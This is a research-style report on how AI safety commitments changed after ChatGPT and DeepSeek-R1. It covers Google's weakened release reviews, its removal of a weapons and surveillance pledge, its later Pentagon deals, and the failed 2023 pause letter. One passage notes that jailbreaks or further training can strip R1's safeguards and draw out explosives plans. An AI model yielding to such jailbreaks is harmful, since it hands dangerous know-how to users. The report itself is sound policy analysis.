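# What happened to AI safety commitments after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

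## The two shocks and how to tell whether a commitment survived

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Developers of large AI models have promised to test them before release, to publish the results, and in a few cases to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Most of these promises carry no legal penalty for breaking them. A company that keeps one while its rivals do not may lose customers and investors, so a promise can become harder to keep once a competitor pulls ahead.

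Twice within 26 months, a release by a rival made companies and governments revise their view of who was ahead. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. This report calls such releases "shocks". Several well-known safety promises were made before one shock or the other, and some have since changed. It is harder to tell whether the shocks caused those changes, because AI companies were already competing before ChatGPT, and a new US administration took office the day R1 came out.

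### ChatGPT

ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge quantity of text which words tend to follow which. OpenAI (2022) released it as a free "research preview" and described its training. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model by quality, and OpenAI trained the model further to produce answers like those ranked highly. OpenAI had started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, so the underlying model was already months old when the public first saw ChatGPT.

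OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) recounts that early testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, and that the company turned for a while to expert chatbots for professionals before releasing ChatGPT almost as a last resort. According to a press account excerpted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people tried it within five days. According to the same account, many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported a UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would make ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time.

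Rivals had particular reason to be surprised, because they had much the same technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters that ChatGPT was nicely done but "nothing revolutionary", and AI researchers generally agreed, according to Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’* Meta had already released two language models of its own in 2022. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 sometimes produced offensive remarks and conspiracy theories, and its science model Galactica did so badly that Meta took the demo down after three days. Many observers thought that Google was moving more slowly than OpenAI because it had more reputation to lose.

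So the surprise was less the science than the public's demand for a chatbot that still made many mistakes. This matters for safety promises because holding back an unreliable model had seemed prudent, but within weeks it looked like a reason companies had fallen behind. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $10 billion in OpenAI.

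### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps in which it can catch its own errors. The best-known model of this type at the time was OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. DeepSeek had its existing model V3 attempt each problem 16 times, checked the answers automatically, and reinforced the attempts that scored above their group's average. An early version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

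In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with o1. That was fair for mathematics, where the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. But o1 led on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and on a test of factual recall (47.0% to 30.1%). The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because the DeepSeek team had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. A near-tie with the leading American model would have attracted notice anyway, but R1's price and licence unsettled people more.

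DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, according to VentureBeat, or about 27 times as much. The cost of training is less certain. The only training figure DeepSeek had published by January 2025 was $5.576 million for V3, the model underneath R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this from 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and states that it excludes all earlier research and experiments. A figure for R1, $294,000 on top of the V3 cost, appeared only in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper that CTV News described as the company's first estimate of R1's training cost. That was too late to have affected events in January. Outside estimates for the whole V3 project run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's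 *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. R1's actual cost therefore remains uncertain, and investors and politicians were reacting to the reported one.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who downloads them can run it. The licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model. By September 2025, users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the platform Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already saved.

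Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training by users can weaken a public model's protections, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) could draw out workable plans for making explosives. They rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and rate it higher only when combined with a separate risk-control system that DeepSeek runs on its own service. People who download the weights don't get that system and would have to build their own. If a comparable model is free to download, the public gains less protection when an American company keeps a promise to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready.

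### The first reactions to R1

The market fell on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after the release, once DeepSeek's chatbot had become popular in the United States. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) shows it above ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more computing power, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had benefited most from that belief. Its shares closed down 16.86%, which erased $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

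*Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025) gives a second figure for the loss, $593.7 billion, with the share price falling from $142.62 to $118.51. Nvidia had roughly 24.5 billion shares, so a fall of $24.11 a share comes to about $591 billion. That is closer to $589 billion, which makes the lower figure the better one, though the two differ by less than 1%. The Nasdaq fell 3.1% that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

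R1's weights and prices had been public for seven days by then, and V3's training cost for about a month. As with ChatGPT, the shock came from how people reacted, some time after specialists could have known the facts.

That evening, President Donald Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which he said needed to concentrate on winning. The Hill's *Trump* also quotes him calling it potentially "very much a positive development" because companies might not have to spend so many billions. Meyer (2025) in *Fortune* judged that DeepSeek had blindsided the administration as much as it had investors. Days earlier, Trump had announced a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

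Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X late the same day. He called R1 impressive, particularly for its price, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and welcomed the competition. The post ended with "we will pull up some releases." Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the wording, and The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took it, almost certainly correctly, to mean that some products would come out sooner than planned. Altman did not name the products or explain how OpenAI would release them sooner. The second omission is the one that matters for safety, because a company can bring a release forward by working faster or by testing less.

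### Kinds of commitment

How much a shock can affect a promise depends on the kind of promise. A principle states a value or an aim, such as developing AI for the benefit of humanity. It seldom specifies an act, so a company can reconcile almost any conduct with it. A voluntary pledge specifies an act, such as red-teaming (letting outside experts try to make a model fail before its release), but breaking the pledge carries no legal penalty.

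An if-then commitment takes effect when a stated condition is met. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards work. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. Companies publish their thresholds, tests and responses in a policy called a safety framework, and most of these policies are voluntary. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets the company loosen its safeguards if rivals do not match them. A company that uses this clause is still following the text of its policy, even if the public understood the policy as a firmer promise.

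Laws differ in that a regulator or a court can enforce them, though legislators can still delay, amend or repeal them. A US president's executive order directs federal agencies while it is in force, but the next president can cancel it without Congress.

### Four verdicts

Suppose a company promises to publish, with every new model, a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Four things can happen to the promise.

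- *Held*: the company does what it wrote. Each model comes out with its card.
- *Bent*: the company keeps the form of the promise and stretches it in practice. A card appears three weeks after the model, or the company labels the model "experimental" and argues that the promise does not apply yet.
- *Revised*: the company rewrites the promise, openly or quietly. "Every new model" becomes "every major new model".
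- *Lapsed*: the company abandons the promise or never fulfils it. New models keep coming and the cards stop.

These verdicts are based on whether conduct matched the wording of the commitment, not on whether a change was wise. A revision can make a promise stricter. "Held" can also be too generous, because an if-then commitment has required very little of its maker if no model has yet reached the threshold.

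### Three tests of cause

A promise that lapsed after a shock did not necessarily lapse because of it. Three tests help to separate the two.

1. Did the change come after the shock?
2. Did the people who made the change give rivalry as a reason?
3. Is there another cause that would have been sufficient by itself?

Timing can rule out a shock as the cause of a change but cannot prove that it was the cause. The relevant date is when the decision was made, which may be months before it was announced. Stated reasons are better evidence, but executives may blame a rival to make a retreat look forced, or avoid mentioning one because the admission would embarrass them. The third test, what would have happened without the release, matters most and is the hardest to apply. Two other causes recur: the change of US government in January 2025 and ordinary commercial rivalry, which would have continued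 without either shock. Where one of these was enough to cause a change, the shock may still have hastened it or supplied an argument for it, but was not necessary.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new presidency and the day DeepSeek released R1. The shared date does not by itself show that the two events were connected.

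The revocation cannot have been a response to R1, because it fails the test of timing. It came on January 20, a week before Trump's "wake-up call" remarks, and DeepSeek did not blindside his administration until the last week of January. Nobody could have cited alarm over R1 as grounds for the decision, because there was no alarm yet. The Republican Party had also promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, months before DeepSeek published even V3, and that promise was a sufficient cause. Decisions that the same administration took in February or later pass the test of timing, so we have to use the other two tests to judge whether they were responses to R1.

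### Timeline

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes a charter with a promise about what it will do if a rival comes close to building human-level AI first.
- June 2018: Google publishes AI principles that rule out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause.
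- 21 July 2023: Seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, publishes a safety framework that includes a promise to pause.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in Paris.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order.
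- 10–11 February 2025: Governments meet in Paris, where the United States and Britain decline to sign a pledge that more than 60 countries back, as reported in Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit*.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs a law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

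## Google's release reviews and its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, promising to test its AI carefully and never to build certain weapons and surveillance technologies. Careful testing became harder after ChatGPT came out, and Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance two weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

### The 2018 Principles

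Google's AI Principles came out of a staff protest. Google had developed AI for Project Maven, a US military project to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google did not renew the contract. On 7 June Pichai published seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application that Google would "not design or deploy": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. In the announcement he called the Principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. The name is a little misleading, because the list of exclusions was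 a voluntary pledge about specific acts.

Google's pledge allowed some military work. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons clause covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, so a general-purpose tool that an army also used for targeting might not be covered. The surveillance clause relied on norms that Google did not identify. Even Maven might have passed, since Google described its purpose as non-offensive. But a company representative told The Verge, in an article that Techyes reproduces, that Google would probably have stayed out of Maven if the Principles had existed earlier. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* added a warning that the list of exclusions "may evolve".

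The promise on testing was looser. Google said it would apply "strong safety and security practices" and, "in appropriate cases", test AI in constrained environments. It set no standard that a product had to meet before release. In practice, the promise depended on the people who reviewed products, including a Responsible Innovation group under Jen Gennai and a panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council.

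With these arrangements in place, Google was for a while cautious about releasing its chatbot, LaMDA. Grant and Metz of The New York Times judged that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT, but Google had let only a small number of people use it. When an employee asked in December 2022 whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of AI research, replied that Google's models were just as capable. They said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because a faulty chatbot could damage its reputation, according to a report copied by Techyes (2022).

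Besides safety, Google had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Grant and Metz quote Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, calling this a "business model issue". Some of Google's apparent caution before ChatGPT may have been meant to protect its search business.

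### What changed after ChatGPT

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Advanced Technology Review Council met and reviewed plans for products that Google wanted to show at its May 2023 conference, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald. Google's management declared a "code red", and Pichai redirected the work of many groups. Citing a memo and an audio recording, Grant and Metz reported that the company reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse and harmful content) and other departments to help build and release new AI products.

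Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, told the council's executives to fast-track AI projects. Gennai attended and described the message to her staff in a recording reviewed by The New York Times: "This is the company priority." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards, according to the newspaper's account, which Communications Today reposted. Gennai's team had already written down concerns about chatbots, including false information, harm to users who become emotionally attached, and mass harassment online.

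By January 2023, Google had prepared a presentation, reviewed by The New York Times, that outlined plans for more than 20 new products that year and three changes to its reviews. A fast track called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products sooner. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

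The slides give some idea of what the recalibration meant. For a planned search engine with chatbot features, Google's priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and remove misinformation. For other products it set a "lower bar", in the words of Deccan Herald's copy, and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words. A spokesperson, Lily Lin, said that Google was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe, but a company can run all the same tests as before and accept worse results.

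### Bard and Bing

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, the same week Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Sraders (2023), in *Despite a rocky start, Google's A.I. chatbot Bard could beat out Microsoft's*, wrote that the contest between the two companies had gone "from zero to 100" that week. Both companies' demonstrations contained factual errors, and Google's share price fell sharply after Bard's demonstration.

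Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, through a waiting list. Shortly before, it had asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Love and Alba, 2023). Two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended against the launch. The New York Times reported, from two people familiar with the process, that Gennai removed that recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks.

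Even by Gennai's own account, the "experiment" label took away the reviewers' power to block a release. That matters more than who edited the document, because a review that cannot stop a release mostly produces a list of things to fix later. Google did restrict Bard at launch, capping the length of exchanges and keeping the chatbot on a site separate from its search engine (Fortune, 2023). Google kept reviewing its products, but it weakened its promise to test by lowering the standard for some of them and shortening the process.

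As far as the evidence goes, ChatGPT caused these changes. They began within weeks of its release, and the memo and recording link them to the threat it posed. No other cause from that winter explains Google's hurry nearly as well. Google would surely have released a chatbot eventually, since Dean told employees in the same December meeting that the company wanted to get its language models into real products, but it didn't need to move Trust and Safety staff within a month to do that. It is unclear how much harm the hurry did, since critics of Bard mostly complained that it was mediocre.

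It is less clear that the AI race weakened safeguards at Microsoft. Its Bing chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, after which Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest of its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people at its peak to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022. ChatGPT cannot have caused that larger cut, because it came out a month later, though an executive told the team at the time that senior management wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The final cut came during 10,000 layoffs across the company, so its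 cause is also hard to isolate.

### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, fifteen days after DeepSeek released R1, Google replaced its *AI Principles*. The new version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It no longer lists applications that Google will not pursue. The table sets each of the four old exclusions beside the nearest passage in the new version.

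| What Google excluded in 2018 | Nearest passage in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, Google proceeds only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google develops and deploys AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | None |
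| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, beyond a general aim of promoting privacy and security |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback, to align AI with those same principles |

The first exclusion is almost unchanged, partly because it always depended on weighing harms against benefits. The fourth is weaker, because Google used to rule out a class of technology and now promises "appropriate" oversight of whatever it builds. Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance.

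Most of the seven objectives from 2018 are still recognisable in the 2025 version, though shorter. Google replaced its commitment to "avoid" unintended results that create risks of harm with one to "mitigate" unintended or harmful outcomes. It dropped its commitments to give people explanations and a chance to appeal, and to offer notice and consent over the use of their data, along with a general commitment to limit harmful or abusive applications.

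By the definitions used here, Google revised the Principles as a whole, and the pledges on weapons and surveillance lapsed. Google was only partly open about this. It added a note at the top of Pichai's 2018 post saying that it had updated the Principles. But its announcement, *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, never mentions the deleted list. When the news agency AFP asked about the deletion, a spokesperson referred it to that announcement, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

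### Why Google dropped the pledge

The reason Hassabis and Manyika published was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should cooperate on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They also noted that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology and bodies such as the G7 had published common standards.

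The phrase may not refer to DeepSeek, even though it appeared a week after the panic over the company's model. The post mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, and American officials and executives had talked about an AI race with China for years before R1. The timing also suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google decided to revise its Principles before the panic. Eight days is a short time for a company of Google's size to notice a threat and rewrite its ethical commitments. Google also published the new Principles together with its annual responsibility report and an update to Google DeepMind's safety framework, both of which take longer than a week to write.

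Other causes also look sufficient to explain why Google dropped the pledge. Pichai attended Trump's inauguration on 20 January, the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, pointed to the revocation in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). Google also abandoned its diversity hiring targets in the week it dropped the pledge, according to Nusca's *Google's AI views evolve in an 'increasingly complex geopolitical landscape'* (2025). The hiring decision is hard to attribute to DeepSeek, and it fits a company adjusting to a new government.

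Google's attitude to protest had changed by 2024, when it fired dozens of employees who had protested against a contract with Israel, and Pichai told staff that "this is a business". In July 2025, five months after the revision, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used documents from a lawsuit to show that the companies had agreed to develop prototypes to "improve military advantage", with uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Google's contract came after the revision, so it cannot prove why Google made the change, but it shows what kind of work was on offer. A company hoping for that work had reason to remove the weapons clause whether or not R1 existed.

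So R1 probably was not necessary. It may have made the argument about competition easier to publish that week.

### Google's defence and its military work in 2026

Google says it kept the substance of its pledge. In the February 2025 post, Hassabis and Manyika promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weigh each project's benefits against its risks. Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Transformer quotes this remark beside the deleted clauses. EPIC replied that Google had replaced specific commitments with imprecise ones and should honour the originals.

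EPIC has the stronger argument. The old weapons clause had a large loophole, and Google could have taken on a lot of military work without breaching it, but employees could cite it when objecting to a particular contract. A promise to weigh benefits against risks gives them much less to cite, because Google decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The difference mattered in practice within about a year. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a staff platform that runs on Google's Gemini models. Daily users rose from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform in August 2026.

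In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The military uses such networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The contract is secret, and its terms are known only from anonymous sources. They say the parties agreed that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that Google has no veto over how the government uses it, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the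 Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

In 2018 Google named technologies it would not build. Under the reported terms of its 2026 Pentagon deal, the law sets the outer limit, and autonomous weapons are acceptable if human oversight is "appropriate". Rivalry plays a part here too, this time with American companies, and Google could see how they had fared after accepting or refusing the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and xAI already had classified deals. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions from its Pentagon contract, and that the Trump administration designated it a supply chain risk and blacklisted it in February 2026.

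Employees objected, as they had over Maven. More than 560 published a letter asking Pichai to refuse such a deal, and within hours news broke that Google had signed one. Walker, who had told executives to hurry in the winter after ChatGPT's release, defended the contract to staff. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop the deal, left and published an essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which called Google's restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. She said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, left the same month and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for military and classified work. Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts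 against its usage policies and its AI Principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Those reviews sometimes end in a refusal. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The 2018 text would have given reviewers a written rule for such a project. The current Principles leave the decision to their judgement, so a later review could approve a similar project without any change to the Principles.

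## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, on 14 March.

No leading lab agreed to pause. Nobody had promised to, so the verdicts used for the other cases on whether a promise was broken don't apply. The letter is included because it asked for a commitment that AI companies would not make at the height of the race that ChatGPT started. Three years later, more than a thousand of their employees signed a milder request.

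### What the institute asked for

The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling existing models and doing other research. The institute also wanted governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, fund safety research and make developers liable for harm.

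The letter did not explain how to tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so its rivals could not have known exactly which of their training runs would exceed it.

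In one passage, the institute's letter quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power behind the most advanced ones. The institute added, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI's statement set no date and committed the company to nothing, so OpenAI could ignore the letter without contradicting itself.

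The institute's page dates the letter 22 March, while Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* gives 29 March, the day the press reported it. According to the FAQs, the institute had circulated the text under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media too early. So 22 March is probably the date of the document and 29 March roughly when the public learned of it. The institute counts the six months from 22 March.

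The letter had just over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the institute's page now shows 31,810. That total may be inaccurate, because people maliciously added false names in the first days and the institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Well-known signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

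### The six months after the letter

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune first reported the letter. At an MIT event in April, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told a Senate committee that the company had no plans to start within six months.

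If Altman's account was accurate, OpenAI came close to doing what the institute asked. But he was describing a plan, which OpenAI could change at any time and nobody outside the company could check. He also spoke only of GPT-5, so OpenAI could have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 under another name without contradicting him.

Google did not pause. In May 2023 it announced that it was training Gemini, its next generation of models. Hurst's Euronews article, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, notes that other companies released new models that summer, including Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Neither was more powerful than GPT-4 overall, so the letter's proposed pause would have allowed both. These releases show that the race continued, but Gemini is better evidence that the labs ignored the request.

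Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on 9 March, before the date on the letter. He announced it in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while letting a newcomer catch up, which gave Musk a commercial reason to sign. He had also warned about AI for years, so we can't tell from his signature which motive mattered more.

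A year after the letter, the institute's executive director conceded that it had not slowed the companies. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up", making vast investments in infrastructure for training larger systems.

### Why nobody paused

The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab might prefer that everyone stop but loses ground if it stops alone. But the institute had no authority over the companies, and OpenAI could not bind Google. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back products may also break competition law. A government could have bound every lab in its territory, but few legislatures pass a law on a new technology within six months.

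No one had a way to verify a pause. Training takes place in private data centres, and the letter did not say who would inspect them or what the inspectors would look for. A lab that suspected its rivals of training in secret would have had little reason to stop.

The institute's FAQs cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then drew up rules for resuming them at the Asilomar conference of 1975. This shows that scientists can stop risky work voluntarily. But many of those biologists worked in universities on public grants, which gave governments a simple way to enforce the rules. The AI labs of 2023, by contrast, had private money and products to sell.

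Many people also worried that a pause would help China. The institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That was plausible in March 2023, but it did not address competition between American companies. Google had opened access to Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. The institute's answer became less plausible when DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

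Finally, people disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023. He thought the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

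Amodei wrote this with three years' hindsight, and the argument is convenient for him because Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023. It is a good argument about technical alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the letter, because companies and governments could have built auditing rules and inspection systems without waiting for dangerous models.

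By 2026 Amodei and many others at the labs had come to think that AI was dangerous enough to justify slowing down, but they still said that no lab could slow down alone. So disagreement about the risk may have been enough to prevent a pause in 2023, but even if the labs had agreed, they probably would not have paused without someone to coordinate them and check that they complied.

### Critics of the letter

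Some critics accused the signatories of "AI hype", or exaggerating what language models could do, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. The letter's first citation is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. All four responded with a statement arguing that the letter drew attention to imagined future systems and away from present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

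The institute replied in its FAQs that it cared about present harms too, and some of its policy proposals, such as liability and watermarks for AI-generated content, would have addressed them. But the critics were right about the pause itself, which exempted every system already on the market and so would have done nothing about the harm those systems were causing.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had hurt its authors' credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. Hoffman had a competing business to protect, but he identified a real weakness, since the people who could stop a training run had not asked for a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, declined to sign because, as he wrote in *Time*, six months was far too little.

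### Whether the letter changed the debate

In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023), the institute claimed a different kind of success for the letter, writing that it had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It noted that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls had shown that Americans preferred a slowdown. Aguirre's retrospective the following March added Biden's executive order and the summit declaration that 28 countries signed in Britain.

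Axios similarly concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but could be succeeding in the longer term. It judged that the letter had made expressing deep fears about AI more normal, and it counted the White House's voluntary commitments among the results of the wider debate. Aguirre told Axios that the British summit was now the best chance of "slowing down" AI, which Axios called a subtle reframing of his original goal.

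The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, wrote in the institute's retrospective that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and that no new laws had passed.

Everything on the organisers' lists also came after ChatGPT, which was already hugely popular before the letter, so it is hard to separate the letter's influence from ChatGPT's. The European Commission had already proposed its AI law in 2021, before either. The effects linked directly to the letter are smaller. According to Hurst, a Senate hearing cited it and the European Parliament formally replied. The institute reported that UNESCO used it to press governments to act faster on AI ethics.

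Better evidence could separate the letter's influence from ChatGPT's. Frequent polls should show concern rising as more people used ChatGPT, from December 2022 onwards, if ChatGPT was the cause, or jumping at the end of March 2023 if the letter was. But GPT-4 came out two weeks before the letter, so it could also explain a jump. Officials' drafts and correspondence would help more, for instance if they showed that a proposal on the most powerful models first appeared in April and that its drafters cited the letter.

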